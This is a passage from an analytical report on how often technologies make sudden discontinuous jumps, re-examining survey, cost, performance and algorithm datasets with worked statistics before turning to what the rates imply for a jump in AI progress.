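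He also argued that if he had wrongly put some "big" jumps in the lower categories, the true rate would be higher and his 24% would be a lower bound. This is correct if he made only that kind of mistake. But the doubts about petroleum and the transistor are about whether he saw jumps where there were none, so 24% isn't a lower bound overall.

His reply shows that the survey is less exposed to the objection than AI Impacts' investigation is, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Surprise and discontinuity can each occur without the other. The first intercontinental ballistic missile was a large jump but, in Grace's view, a predictable one. The pandemic surprised most governments even though the trend didn't jump.

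Counting surprises would also be difficult, because almost any important technology surprises somebody. A European warship would have astonished the Aztecs in any decade. Researchers would have to specify whose surprise counts, then find evidence of what those people expected at the time. Such evidence is even rarer than data on performance. The objection is a good reason not to treat 24% as the chance that a technology will catch people unprepared, but it doesn't provide a better estimate of that chance.

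### Blind ratings by several judges

All these second opinions came from people who had already seen Sempere's verdicts, and many of them were arguing about AI at the time. The AI Impacts researcher who found the overlap liked the idea of several people doing similar investigations to see whether their results converge. This would be more informative if the judges didn't see each other's verdicts or Sempere's, and ideally didn't know what their verdicts were for. They would also have to judge all 50 technologies, so that they could add jumps as well as remove them.

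Two judges can report the same rate while disagreeing about many technologies. Suppose that each finds 12 "big" jumps but only 8 of the technologies are the same. They agree on those 8 and on the 34 that neither chose, which makes 42 of 50, or 84%. That sounds impressive, but two people who each picked 12 technologies at random would agree on about 64%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement beyond chance, corrects for this:

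κ = (0.84 − 0.64) ÷ (1 − 0.64) ≈ 0.56

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. A low value would show that people use the word "big" differently, even if their totals were similar.

With three judges, one could estimate how often each goes wrong. The seven unknowns are the true rate and, for each judge, the share of false alarms and the share of missed jumps. Three yes-or-no verdicts can combine in eight ways, and the shares of technologies with each combination add up to 100%, so they provide seven independent numbers. That is just enough to solve for the unknowns if the judges make their mistakes independently. With only 50 technologies, the estimates would be very rough.

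It would help if the judges wrote down a metric and an event before giving a verdict. Much of the argument about petroleum was about which metric Sempere had meant, and "aviation" can refer to an event in 1902 or one in 1919. The AI Impacts researcher also suggested spot-checking some entries, and the best to start with are the five "big" technologies that the group had not investigated. Measuring those five would replace the range of 6% to 16% with a single figure for the share of the 50 technologies whose "big" jump is also large and robust.

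## How the rate changes with the unit counted: fields, metrics and years

Even if everyone agreed on which advances were jumps, the rate would depend on the unit counted. "Aviation" is a single entry on Sempere's list, but aircraft have separate records for speed, altitude, range and many other metrics. A rate per field and a rate per year can differ by a factor of more than a hundred and both be correct.

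### Many metrics in one field

Suppose that each metric has a 3% chance of ever showing a jump, and that a field has ten metrics that jump independently of each other. The chance that at least one of them jumps is:

1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.74 = 26%

About a quarter of fields would then have a jump somewhere, which is close to Sempere's 24%, although 97% of metrics would never have one. The result depends heavily on the number of metrics:

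| Independent metrics in the field | Chance of at least one jump |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 2 | 6% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 78% |
| 100 | 95% |

No field has a fixed number of metrics. AI Impacts lists eight for cotton ginning and notes that even these aren't completely specific. For instance, measuring how much cotton users gin in a day also requires deciding which sources to trust and how long to look for them. Someone who split a field into enough metrics could be almost certain of finding a jump.

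The assumption of independence is also unrealistic. A better gin would probably increase the cotton ginned per day and per worker and reduce the cost at the same time. If the ten metrics were really two groups of five, and each group always jumped together, the chance would be 6% instead of 26%. If all ten always jumped together, it would be 3%.

An AI Impacts researcher suggested that broad entries such as robotics, unlike narrow ones such as condoms, may have raised the rate of sudden jumps in Sempere's survey.

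### Broad and narrow technologies

Sempere checked this by sorting his 50 technologies into 21 broad ones and 29 narrow ones. He asked whether each had more than one broad subcategory, and also relied on his intuition about whether the field felt broad. *Techprior database broad vs specific categories* gives these results:

| Size of jump | Broad | Narrow |
|---|---|---|
| "Big" | 5 (24%) | 7 (24%) |
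| Medium | 6 (29%) | 3 (10%) |
| Small | 3 (14%) | 8 (28%) |
| None | 7 (33%) | 11 (38%) |

(This version swaps the sizes of two jumps, making the diesel car "big" and the transistor medium. Both technologies are narrow, so the totals are still right.)

"Big" jumps were equally common in both groups. Medium jumps were almost three times as common in broad fields, which Sempere thought was somewhat consistent with the researcher's idea.

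Fifty technologies are too few to show whether broad fields or narrow technologies jump more often. The 95% interval for the difference in "big" jumps runs from about 24 percentage points higher for narrow technologies to about 24 points higher for broad ones. If broad fields were twice as likely to jump, at 30% compared with 15%, a survey of this size would find a statistically significant difference only about a quarter of the time. Raising that to 80% would take roughly 120 technologies of each kind. The difference in medium jumps could easily be luck too. If the nine medium jumps were scattered at random over the 50 technologies, six or more would land in the broad group about 10% of the time.

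The sorting into broad and narrow technologies is also debatable, so the exact tie at 24% is partly a coincidence. Sempere counted rockets and spaceflight as narrow, and film and aluminium as broad. Moving rockets and spaceflight to the broad group would change the shares with a "big" jump to 30% for broad and 19% for narrow. Moving aluminium and petroleum to the narrow group instead would change them to 16% for broad and 29% for narrow.

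The results make an extreme version of the idea unlikely. If narrow technologies had only two independent metrics, each with a 3% chance of a jump, about 6% of them would jump. A sample of 29 would then contain seven or more jumps less than 1% of the time. But the narrow group includes radio and the automobile, which could each be measured in dozens of ways, so "narrow" here doesn't mean "few metrics".

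Sempere's counter-hypothesis was that broad fields may attract more talent and money, and that a whole field may be harder to improve by a given percentage. Making candles 1% better, for example, is probably easier than making aviation 1% better. A broad field has more places where a jump could happen, but each jump would matter less to the whole field.

For example, suppose a field has ten equally important parts, all improving by 2% a year, and one part suddenly doubles in performance. The doubling equals 35 years of progress for that part. It improves the field as a whole by only 10%, or about 5 years of progress, so AI Impacts would record a discontinuity in the part but not in the field.

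Broad fields should jump more often than narrow ones if a jump in any part of the field counts, but not necessarily if the whole field has to improve suddenly. The AI Impacts researcher noticed that Sempere's jumps mostly changed a field substantially, rather than improving only a small part of it. This could explain why his "big" jumps were no more common in broad fields, though nobody has tested this explanation.

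Grace would similarly expect the top speed of Volkswagens to be jumpier than the top speed of cars, and the top speed of cars to be jumpier than that of all transport, because jumps in narrow trends should average out. But she noticed that a broad record can jump when a narrow technology overtakes everything else. In 1957, pellets launched into space were 864,000 kilometres away after one day, about 35 years ahead of the altitude record for all man-made objects. Grace thinks they would have been less surprising to someone who had followed only liquid-fuel rockets. Broadening a metric can therefore create jumps if the metric is a record, though it can smooth them out if the metric is an average.

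### Areas, trends and events

The AI Impacts collection also gives different rates for different units. Of its 38 trends, 12 had a large and robust jump, or 32%. AI Impacts groups these trends into 21 areas but doesn't report a share for areas. Matching the ten events behind the jumps to the list of areas gives nine areas with at least one:

- ship size
- transatlantic passenger travel
- transatlantic messages
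- long-range military payloads
- bridge spans
- altitude
- nuclear weapons
- superconductors
- structure heights

Counted by area, the rate is nine of 21, or 43%, which is 11 percentage points higher than the rate by trend from the same evidence. For example, nuclear weapons jumped in explosive power per weight but not clearly in explosive power per dollar, so they count as one success out of two by trend and one out of one by area.

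Treating near-copies as a single trend lowers the rate. The Pyramid of Djoser caused a jump in three height trends, and the *Great Eastern* caused one in two ship trends. Merging each group into one trend leaves 9 trends with jumps out of 35, or 26%. Merging only trends that jumped biases the rate downward, so one should also merge the three similar measures of particle accelerators, none of which jumped. The rate is then 9 of 33, or 27%.

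Areas can also overlap. Passengers, messages and military payloads are separate areas, but all three are about crossing the Atlantic quickly. Combining them leaves sudden jumps in 7 of 19 areas, or 37%. The same ten events give rates from 26% to 43%, depending on the unit counted.

### Product features and other metrics

The type of metric makes a bigger difference than the grouping. Product features, such as the size of a ship, had an average of 4.6 discontinuities per trend, compared with 0.7 for all other metrics. AI Impacts gives a finer breakdown, which includes jumps that weren't robust:

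| Type of metric | Trends | Jumps per trend | Share with any jump | Share with a large jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product features | 16 | 4.6 | 81% | 69% |
| Technical features | 8 | 1.0 | 50% | 38% |
| Product performance | 6 | 0.3 | 33% | 0% |
| Other types | 8 | 0.6 | 13% | 13% |

Technical features are basic physical quantities, such as the intensity of a light source. Product performance, such as the amount of cotton one person can gin in a day, is closer to a product's purpose.

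The gap between product features and the other metrics is smaller if one counts trends with any jump instead of the number of jumps. Product features had almost seven times as many jumps per trend, but were only about two and a half times as likely to have any (81% compared with 32%). Some product features jumped repeatedly. The two warship trends had 17 jumps between them, though leaving them out only lowers the average for product features from 4.6 to 4.0.

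The overall rate therefore depends on the mix of metrics. Large jumps occurred in 69% of product features and 18% of the other trends. Product features made up 42% of the collection, so the overall share was 39%. It would have been 23% if product features had made up 10% of the collection, and 59% if they had made up 80%. Nobody can say which mix is right, because there is no list of all metrics. A forecaster would do better to choose the metric first and then use the rate for metrics of that type.

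However, these rates come from a selected sample, and Grace warns that people may be better at noticing jumps in some types of metric. An unusually large ship is easier to notice than a sudden improvement in a laboratory measurement, so the true gap between product features and technical metrics may be smaller.

### Waiting times

The share of fields or trends that had a jump doesn't measure how soon a jump will come. Sempere tried to estimate this by recording the year of the first "big" jump in each of his 12 technologies and calculating how long it had taken to arrive.

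Sempere's first calculation started from the earliest mention of each technology. The 12 waiting times add up to 12,658 years, or 1,055 years on average, which suggests a chance of about 0.1% a year. But the average is misleading, because four technologies with extremely long histories account for 89% of the total. He dates petroleum to 2000 BC, printing to 1000 BC, aviation to 630 BC and aluminium to 500 BC. The median wait is only about 167 years.

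He then left out printing, the only technology with a "big" jump before 1850, and started the clock in 1750 for any technology that was older than that. The remaining 11 waiting times are:

13, 31, 32, 47, 65, 92, 100, 136, 138, 152 and 163 years

These add up to 969 years, an average of 88 years. Dividing one by 88 gives about 1.1%, which Sempere rounds to 1% a year.

Choosing a different starting year changes this average too. Petroleum, aluminium, rockets, aviation and the automobile have the five longest waits. All five are older than 1750, so their waits are just the number of years from 1750 to the jump. Starting in 1700 would raise the average to 111 years, and starting in 1800 would lower it to 65. The other six technologies began after 1750 and had an average wait of 47 years.

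Some of the dates are also debatable. Sempere dated radio's first "big" jump to 1957, but counting Marconi's success instead would shorten the time before that first jump by more than fifty years.

The more important limitation is that the 1% applies only to technologies that had a jump. Suppose that 10 technologies out of 100 jump after 50 years each, and the other 90 go 200 years without jumping. The average wait among those that jumped is 50 years, so the rate appears to be 2% a year. But the 100 technologies had only 10 jumps in a combined 18,500 years (10 × 50 + 90 × 200), so the actual rate is about 0.05% a year, or 37 times lower.

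### Jumps divided by exposure

It is better to divide the number of jumps by the total years in which the technologies could have jumped, including those that never did. Sempere didn't do this, but his database contains the dates needed. The calculation below counts each technology's years from its earliest mention or 1750, whichever is later, until its first "big" jump, or until 2020 if it had none. It leaves out printing, which jumped before 1750. For the six technologies with no date of first mention, it uses the earliest other date the database gives for each.

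| Group | Technologies | Years of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| "Big" jump after 1750 | 11 | 969 |
| No "big" jump, older than 1750 | 24 | 24 × 270 = 6,480 |
| No "big" jump, began after 1750 | 14 | 2,080 |
| Total | 49 | 9,529 |

The rate is then:

11 ÷ 9,529 ≈ 0.0012, or about 0.12% a year

With only 11 jumps, the 95% interval is wide, at about 0.06% to 0.21%. The rate also depends on Sempere's judgements. Dropping petroleum, radar, radio and the transistor, the four "big" jumps that looked most doubtful on review, would leave 7 jumps in 9,911 years, or 0.07%. (The exposure rises because these four technologies would have gone without a jump until 2020.)

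At 0.12% a year, a technology has about a 1.1% chance of a "big" jump in the next ten years. Applying the 1% figure to every technology would wrongly put that chance at almost 10%.

AI Impacts' rate of 0.1% per trend per year is nearly the same as Sempere's, but partly by coincidence. Counting by technology should raise Sempere's rate, because a technology has many metrics that could jump and a trend has only one. The "big" standard should also raise it, because it is looser than AI Impacts' "large and robust". If only three sevenths of the "big" jumps met the stricter standard, as in the overlap between the two studies, Sempere's rate would fall to about 0.05%. AI Impacts' methods should raise its rate too, because the group chose trends that seemed likely to jump and averaged the rates of separate trends instead of pooling their years.

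Averaging the rates of different trends gives short trends as much weight as long ones. Suppose one trend has a jump in 100 years and another has none in 4,900 years. The average of their rates is 0.5% a year, but pooling their years gives one jump in 5,000 years, or 0.02% a year. AI Impacts gets the same 0.02% when it pools all its years, because a few of its trends are very long.

The rate also falls in Sempere's data, to about 0.01%, if we count each technology's years from its first mention instead of from 1750. The total then grows to roughly 126,000 years, half of it from pottery and furniture. Few people would base a forecast about modern technology on how rarely furniture improved in the Stone Age, so some cut-off is reasonable. The choice of 1750 isn't critical, since starting in 1800 would give 0.14%.

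### Why a constant yearly rate is doubtful

A single yearly rate is most useful if the chance of a jump stays about the same over time. Sempere's dates suggest that it doesn't. Splitting the same 9,529 years into periods gives:

| Period | First "big" jumps | Years of exposure | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1750–1849 | 0 | 3,060 | 0% |
| 1850–1899 | 3 | 1,806 | 0.17% |
| 1900–1959 | 7 | 2,370 | 0.30% |
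| 1960–2019 | 1 | 2,293 | 0.04% |

If the rate were a constant 0.12%, we would expect three or four jumps between 1750 and 1849, with only about a 3% chance of none. The rate from 1850 onwards is 0.17%.

Similarly, nine of AI Impacts' ten large and robust jumps happened after 1800. The exception is the Pyramid of Djoser. Grace suggests that this may be partly because progress sped up, but that the data could also explain it. Records are much better for recent centuries, which makes it easier for a jump to count as robust. Sempere relied on Wikipedia articles, which probably contain far more detail about the nineteenth century than about the ninth.

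There were fewer jumps after 1960, and better data can't easily explain why. Grace's collection has the same pattern, with seven of the nine robust events since 1900 happening by 1960. This is perhaps because the faster a technology improves, the larger an advance has to be to count as a century of progress. In Sempere's survey, the technologies most prone to jumping may also have jumped already and so left the count. His list includes very few technologies that began after 1950, and it might take decades to recognise a recent jump as "big". The fall from seven jumps to one may also be partly chance, since the numbers are small.

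The chance of a jump may also depend on a technology's age. Sempere mentions that technologies could have a minimum wait after invention, or that the chance could differ between the inventor's generation and later ones. In his data, technologies that began after 1750 had 6 jumps in 2,360 years (0.25% a year), while older ones had 5 in 7,169 (0.07%). But the six include nuclear weapons, spaceflight and PCR, which he marked as jumping at the beginning. Without these three, the rate for newer technologies falls to about 0.12%, and the difference is too small to mean much.

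Sempere's own estimate of 0.1% combines a 10% chance that a technology ever jumps with a 1% chance per year for those that do, so it implies that the chance falls the longer a technology goes without a jump. After 100 years without one, the chance that a technology will ever jump has fallen from 10% to about 4%, and its chance of jumping in the next year is about 0.04%. If all technologies had the same constant rate, a century without a jump would not change the chance for the next year.

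Economists have also studied whether basic innovations (the major ones that many people believe drive economic growth) come in clusters. If they arrived independently at a constant rate, the number per year would follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. *Breaking the waves* tests several definitions of clustering and finds support only for the weakest, overdispersion, in which the variance of the yearly counts is greater than their mean. In *Cycles in basic innovations*, De Groot and Franses (2005) fit a model with regular waves to yearly counts from 1764 to 1976 and find signs of cycles lasting 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years.

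The evidence for the longest cycle is rather weak, because 213 years of data contain only about three and a half repetitions of it. The finding of overdispersion is more modest and easier to believe. Both papers count major innovations, not jumps on a metric, so they are only indirect evidence about discontinuities. But if jumps also bunch together, the 0.12% figure could be a good average over two centuries and still be several times too high or too low for a particular decade. Three of Sempere's 11 jumps are dated 1957, and two of them, radio and the transistor, partly share a cause.

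## Collections of measured performance and cost data

Sempere and AI Impacts both set out to count jumps. Economists, marketing researchers and computer scientists have collected records of technological progress for other reasons, so an interest in jumps can't have influenced what they included. But these records have selection problems of their own, and only one collection gives a figure that can be roughly compared with the 24% estimate.

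### Cost as a random walk

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied how far we can trust forecasts that extend a past trend. They gathered 66 records of unit cost for products including transistors, solar modules, plastics, milk and beer, choosing them mainly because the data were available. They kept the 53 in which cost had fallen by a statistically significant amount.

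Their model is a random walk with drift:

ln(cost this year) = ln(cost last year) + μ + noise

Here μ is the average yearly change, which is negative if the technology is getting cheaper, and K, the volatility, is the standard deviation of the noise. For solar modules, μ is −0.10 and K is 0.15, so in about two years out of three, the price should end the year between 22% lower and 5% higher than it started.

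In a random walk, a lucky year lowers the cost permanently, so the next forecast starts from the new cost and applies the old rate of progress. AI Impacts treats a first jump the same way.

Farmer and Lafond tested the model by pretending to be at some date in the past, estimating μ and K from the previous five changes, and forecasting costs up to 20 years ahead. They made 6,391 such forecasts. For a forecast τ years ahead based on m past changes, the variance of the error should be:

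K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from shocks that accumulate over the forecast period, and the second from errors in estimating the trend. For a ten-year forecast based on five changes, the expression in brackets is 10 + 20 = 30, so the typical error is √30, or about 5.5, times the yearly volatility.

The errors grew with forecast length much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as expected. Farmer and Lafond corrected for this by including 63% of the previous year's shock in each year's change. They chose 63% to match the errors, which partly guaranteed a better fit, but the same value worked for all 20 forecast lengths. With this correction, the distribution of errors also matched the prediction.

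### Thin and fat tails

This success may seem to leave little room for jumps. Suppose that solar modules got ten years ahead of the trend in a single year. They would need eleven years of progress in that year, because one year would have passed anyway, so the price would have to fall by two thirds. The surplus over the expected change, in standard deviations, is:

(11 × 0.10 − 0.10) ÷ 0.15 ≈ 6.7

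If the noise follows a normal distribution, as the model assumes, this should happen about once in 76 billion years. A jump of a hundred years is even less likely, since modules would have to become about 24,000 times cheaper in one year, compared with about 2,330 times cheaper over the whole period from 1956 to 2013.

The normal distribution has very thin tails, so it makes extreme events extremely unlikely. Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom is also bell-shaped but has much fatter tails. Scaled to the same 15% volatility, it predicts a ten-year jump about once in 1,400 years. That is more than 50 million times as often as the normal distribution predicts, even though the two would look fairly similar in most years.

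Farmer and Lafond found little evidence of fat tails in the forecast errors. They simulated random walks with fat-tailed noise and found that it mostly makes short-range forecasts worse. The real forecasts were worse than the simple model predicted at both short and long range, so fat tails couldn't be the main thing missing from the model. Fat tails could still be present, and there are two reasons this test would have had trouble detecting them.

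One possible explanation for the very large errors is that the researchers measured each error against a volatility estimated from only five changes. Such an estimate is sometimes far too low by chance, which makes an ordinary error look enormous. The scaled errors should therefore follow a fat-tailed distribution even if the yearly noise is normal. By my calculation from that distribution, even without any jumps, an apparent surplus of 6.7 standard deviations should turn up about once in 760 forecasts.

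The other reason is that there is little data. The 53 series contain about 1,000 data points, or 950 changes from one point to the next. If every series behaved like solar modules with fat-tailed noise, we would expect fewer than one ten-year jump among them, with about a 50% chance of none. AI Impacts' rate of 0.1% a year for large, robust jumps implies about one in the whole collection, with a 39% chance of none, so finding none would be compatible with that rate.

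Farmer and Lafond mention several clear structural breaks in their data, where a trend changed, but they don't count jumps. They didn't model the breaks, though their tests include the resulting errors, and they conclude that such breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. This is good evidence against frequent, large departures from trend in the costs of technologies that are improving. It has little bearing on whether a jump comes once in a thousand years or once in a million.

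### How a jump can disappear from the data

The rule for keeping a series would have excluded the most discontinuous technologies. Farmer and Lafond used a t-test, which compares the average yearly change with its uncertainty:

t = size of the average change ÷ (standard deviation ÷ √n)

Here n is the number of yearly changes. Suppose a product's cost stays flat in 19 years out of 20 and falls by 90% in the other. On the log scale, the single fall is 2.3, so the average is 2.3 ÷ 20 = 0.115 and the standard deviation is about 0.51. Then:

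t = 0.115 ÷ (0.51 ÷ √20) ≈ 1

A technology that made all of its progress in one jump could never have passed Farmer and Lafond's test, because its t would be 1 regardless of the size of the jump or the length of the series. A t of 1 corresponds to a p-value of about 16%, and they dropped every series above 10%. If the cost had fallen by 99.99%, the average and the standard deviation would both have been larger, and t would still have been 1.

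The 13 dropped series don't look like one-jump technologies. They include crude oil, motor gasoline, corn, refined sugar and nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. The exclusion rule was reasonable for a study of technologies that improve. But because of it, the absence of one-jump technologies from the 53 remaining series is no evidence that they are rare.

Yearly averages can also hide a jump, and Farmer and Lafond note that many of their data points are yearly averages. Suppose the price of a solar module drops from $100 to $33 at the end of June, which is the ten-year jump from the earlier example. The average price is $100 the year before, $66.50 that year and $33 the year after. The record then shows two falls, about three and six years ahead of the trend, and neither reaches the ten years that AI Impacts requires. Averaging also makes years of fast improvement tend to follow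 one another, so it may explain some of the 63% carry-over between years.

Price data can also miss changes in quality. Television sets improved greatly, but a record of the price per set leaves out the improvement, so a sudden advance in picture quality at a constant price would not appear in it.

### Steps in performance

Performance records look much more jagged than cost records. Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, studied 25 technologies in six markets, including lighting, computer memory, monitors and car batteries. For each market they picked the attribute that mattered most to buyers, such as light output per watt, and recorded how the best commercial product performed on it each year. These records typically stay flat for some years, rise, and then stay flat again.

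Sood and colleagues built a "step and wait" model to describe this. It estimates each technology's typical step size and typical wait between steps, partly from that technology's own history and partly from the other technologies. It then adjusts both for circumstances such as the number of competing technologies. To forecast, the model keeps performance flat for the expected wait, adds the expected step, and repeats.

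The researchers hid the last five years of each record and compared the forecasts with what happened. The step-and-wait model had a median error of 0.13 on the log scale, against 0.30 for exponential growth with the same adjustments. Without the adjustments, the errors were 0.20 for step-and-wait and 0.45 for exponential growth. A forecast of no change had an error of 0.24, which was better than exponential growth without the adjustments and all the S-shaped curves they tried.

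This might sound like strong support for discontinuous progress, but Sood and colleagues count any improvement as a step, "however small". A record of the best product on sale has to be a staircase, since nothing can change between one record-breaking product and the next. The question for this report's purposes is how far a step rises above the trend through the earlier steps. Using AI Impacts' measure, with the average step and wait as the past trend, the answer is:

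years early = (step ÷ average step) × average wait − actual wait

A step of average size that follows a wait of average length is zero years ahead of the trend. A technology could therefore improve only in steps for a century and never have a discontinuity.

The formula also gives the size a step must have, after an average wait, to come ten years early. These are the results for four of the technologies, based on the averages that Sood and colleagues estimate. (Steps are multiplied on the ordinary scale but added on the log scale, where the calculation takes place.)

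| Technology | Average wait | Average step | Step needed to be ten years early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incandescent lighting | 19.7 years | 1.12 times better | 1.18 times |
| LED lighting | 3.6 years | 1.4 times better | 3.6 times |
| Magnetic memory | 1.25 years | 1.4 times better | 23 times |
| Fibre-optic data transfer | 1.9 years | 8.9 times better | 1 million times |

An 18% improvement in incandescent bulbs would count as a moderate discontinuity, but a hundredfold improvement in fibre optics would not. The fibre-optic figure is especially rough. Sood and colleagues also fitted an ordinary exponential curve to each technology, and the curve for fibre optics shows much slower growth. At that rate, the improvement needed would be less than 200-fold.

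Only four of the 25 technologies have an average wait of ten years or more, and three of those are types of lighting. Slow technologies like these would probably account for most of the ten-year discontinuities in this collection.

Slow progress makes discontinuities easier to find in cost data too. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of primary aluminium fell by about 2% a year with a volatility of 8%. A one-year fall equal to ten years of progress is only 2.5 standard deviations, which normally distributed noise would produce about once in 160 years. Some "jumps" in such a series would just be fluctuations in the price of the metal.

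The performance data also give some support to the idea that jumps became rarer after 1960 because steeper trends are harder to exceed. Sood and colleagues found that newer technologies improve faster, in larger steps and with less time between them.

The same technology can look smooth or stepped depending on how often it is measured. The performance of magnetic storage, for example, rose in steps of about 40% roughly every 15 months. But a forecaster who checks the cost of hard disks once a year sees an uneven but fairly steady decline, which Farmer and Lafond's random walk describes well enough.

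### Algorithms

Algorithms are the best candidates for large jumps in these collections, because a new idea can make a calculation millions of times faster without anyone building a machine. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) surveyed 113 families of algorithms, each of which solves one problem, such as sorting a list. They took the families from 57 textbooks covering 11 fields, with one textbook per field for each decade since the 1960s, where available. They then searched the research literature for every improvement.

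They measured how the number of operations an algorithm needs grows with n, the number of data points. If one algorithm needs n³ operations and the next needs n², the second is n times faster, or a million times faster for a million data points. The size of an improvement therefore depends on the size of the problem. In the nearest-neighbour search family, the total gain ranges from 15 times for a hundred data points to about 4 million times for a hundred million.

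Just under half the algorithm families showed little or no improvement, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average. Sherry and Thompson write that improvements in algorithms were "large, but infrequent", whereas computer hardware improved smoothly. The average family had only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm.

The 14% are mostly problems that went from exponential to polynomial time. When n is a thousand, an exponential algorithm might need 2ⁿ operations, which no computer could finish, while a polynomial one might need n³, which is easy. A gain of 1,000% a year for 40 years would multiply speed by a number with 42 digits. Nobody could have run the old algorithm on a problem of that size, so nobody experienced such a speed-up, and the figure is better read as identifying problems that became possible to solve.

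One example is the optimal binary search tree, which arranges data so that a computer can look things up quickly. The obvious way to build one takes exponential time. In 1971 Donald Knuth found a method that takes n³ operations, and Hu and Tucker found one that takes about n log n.

This was surely a sudden advance, but it is hard to express in years of progress because there was no earlier trend. AI Impacts doesn't measure data points with fewer than two predecessors, which excludes the first improvement in every family.

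Where a trend exists, a huge first jump can hide the next one. For example, the maximum subarray problem asks for the stretch of a list of numbers with the largest sum. In 1977 the first solution took n³ operations for a list of n numbers. Within two years, researchers had reduced this to n² and then to n log n, which for a million numbers is 50 billion times faster than the first solution. In 1982 Jay Kadane reduced it to n, which was another 20 times faster. At the rate of the previous two years, a 20-fold improvement would have taken about three months, so Kadane's algorithm came almost three years later than expected from that rate.

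Sherry and Thompson also calculate yearly rates by dividing the number of improvements by the number of families that could have improved. From 1940 to 2019, an n³ family had a 1.55% chance per year of moving to n², and an n² family had a 0.5% chance of moving to n. Those rates are 5 to 15 times the rate of 0.1% a year for large, robust jumps in technologies, but they include big improvements that had no trend to be compared with.

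Some of the jumps are only theoretical. The Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm of 1990 needs fewer operations to multiply very large matrices, but as far as Sherry and Thompson know, nobody has ever implemented it, because its fixed overhead is too large. To check whether this was typical, they reconstructed the full number of steps, including overhead, for 65% of the algorithm families. The improvements were nearly the same size, so most of the measured gains don't depend on ignoring overhead.

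### Where the records begin

Cost records usually begin when a product goes on sale, so they may miss the largest jump. Solar modules cost about $1,910 per watt in 1956 (in 2013 dollars), but the yearly series that Farmer and Lafond used for their forecast covers only the 34 years ending in 2013. Working back from the 2013 price, assuming a 10% yearly decline, gives a cost of about $22 per watt at the start of that series. If this is roughly right, the price had already fallen by almost 99%, at nearly twice the later rate. The yearly series starts too late to show whether that early fall was smooth or sudden.

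*Technological Discontinuities and Dominant Designs* (Anderson and Tushman, 1990) gives a reason to expect such gaps. It describes a cycle in the cement, glass and minicomputer industries in which a breakthrough leads to competing designs until one becomes the standard, and progress then turns incremental. The breakthrough version itself never became the standard, and sales always peaked after the standard had emerged, so price records that start once a product sells widely will probably miss the breakthrough. The study can't provide a base rate, because it examined what follows breakthroughs in three industries and not how many industries have them.

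Sood and colleagues likewise include only commercial products, and they measure each technology relative to its first year on the market. Their data therefore can't show whether the first LED lamp was a jump or a disappointment compared with older lamps. Sherry and Thompson start with the first algorithm for each problem, which is often a brute-force method that nobody would choose for a large problem, so the first better algorithm looks like an enormous advance. The commercial records are therefore likely to contain too few jumps at the start of a technology, and the algorithm records are likely to contain too many.

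Cost series also cover an unusual part of technology. Farmer and Lafond's series come from chemistry, genomics, energy, computer hardware, consumer goods and food. None measures anything like the ten events on Grace's list, and there is no series for the height of buildings or the speed of missiles. Because many people work hard to lower costs, costs may also change more smoothly than other features of the same technologies, as they did for nuclear weapons.

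### Which results are comparable with 24%

Even the word "discontinuity" means different things in these studies. Verhoeven and colleagues analysed 4,407 articles that call innovations "radical", "breakthrough", "discontinuous" or "disruptive", and concluded that the labels are as ambiguous as they were two decades ago. The four collections compare as follows:

| Collection | Unit and sample | What counts as a jump | Result | Comparable with 24%? |
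|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer and Lafond | 53 cost series with significant improvement | Not defined | A model without jumps predicts the errors well | No |
| Sood and colleagues | 25 commercial technologies | Any improvement in the best product | Average waits of 1.25 to 19.7 years | No |
| Anderson and Tushman | 3 industries | A technological breakthrough | A description of what follows | No |
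| Sherry and Thompson | 110 algorithm families with measurable rates | No threshold, but 1,000% a year marks the fastest group | 14% | Roughly |

Sherry and Thompson's 14% is the estimate most comparable to Sempere's, because both studies started from lists that others had compiled for another purpose and examined every entry. With 110 families, the sampling interval is about 8% to 21%. This overlaps with the 14% to 37% interval for Sempere's survey, so the difference between the two estimates could easily be due to chance.

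The comparison is still loose because the 14% is a share of families with extremely fast average progress, which a family could reach through several steps instead of one. Textbook authors may also prefer problems with a clever solution. If a transformative improvement made a family twice as likely to appear in a textbook, the true share would be about 8%. On the other hand, some families that never improved may have started with the best possible algorithm and so had no chance to jump. Counting only the families that improved noticeably would raise the share to a bit over a quarter.

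Applying AI Impacts' formula to all 66 cost series, including the 13 that Farmer and Lafond dropped, could provide a comparable figure. It would probably be far below 24%, but this would not contradict Sempere, because the cost series are shorter. The 53 series that Farmer and Lafond kept have an average of 19 data points, while the technologies in the exposure calculation for Sempere's survey had an average of 194 years in which to jump. At the same rate of 0.12% a year, only about 2% of the cost series would contain a jump.

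## Applying the rate to one technology: artificial intelligence

Sempere estimated that 10% of technologies ever have a large and robust jump, at a rate of about 1% a year for those that do. For AI, he raised these figures to roughly 30% and 2%. He says he had no principled method, relied on his experience as a forecaster, and might change the numbers substantially if he thought about them more. The only specific evidence he mentions is that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was "maybe a discontinuity".

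Going from 10% to 30% takes fairly strong evidence. The odds rise almost fourfold, from 1:9 to 3:7, so what Sempere knew about AI would have to be about four times as likely if AI is a technology that jumps as if it isn't. He arguably should have started lower, too. AI research was already about 60 years old, and by his own figures, a technology that has gone 60 years without a jump has slightly less than a 6% chance of ever having one. Getting from there to 30% requires evidence that is seven times as likely if AI is a technology that jumps as if it isn't.

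Even so, 30% implies only a small chance of a jump soon. At 2% a year, a technology that is going to jump has an 18% chance of doing so within ten years. Multiplying by 30% gives 5.5%, compared with about 1% for technologies in general on Sempere's figures. He adds that one might argue the numbers apply only while humans do the research. He also suggests repeating his survey with a list of events from the history of computing, which would give a reference class closer to AI.

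### A jump at one particular moment

Rohin Shah, who reviewed Sempere's "big" jumps, accepted 24% as the chance that a field has a big jump at some point. But he estimated a chance of 5% or less that a jump would happen around the time AI first reaches roughly human-level intelligence, and gave four reasons.

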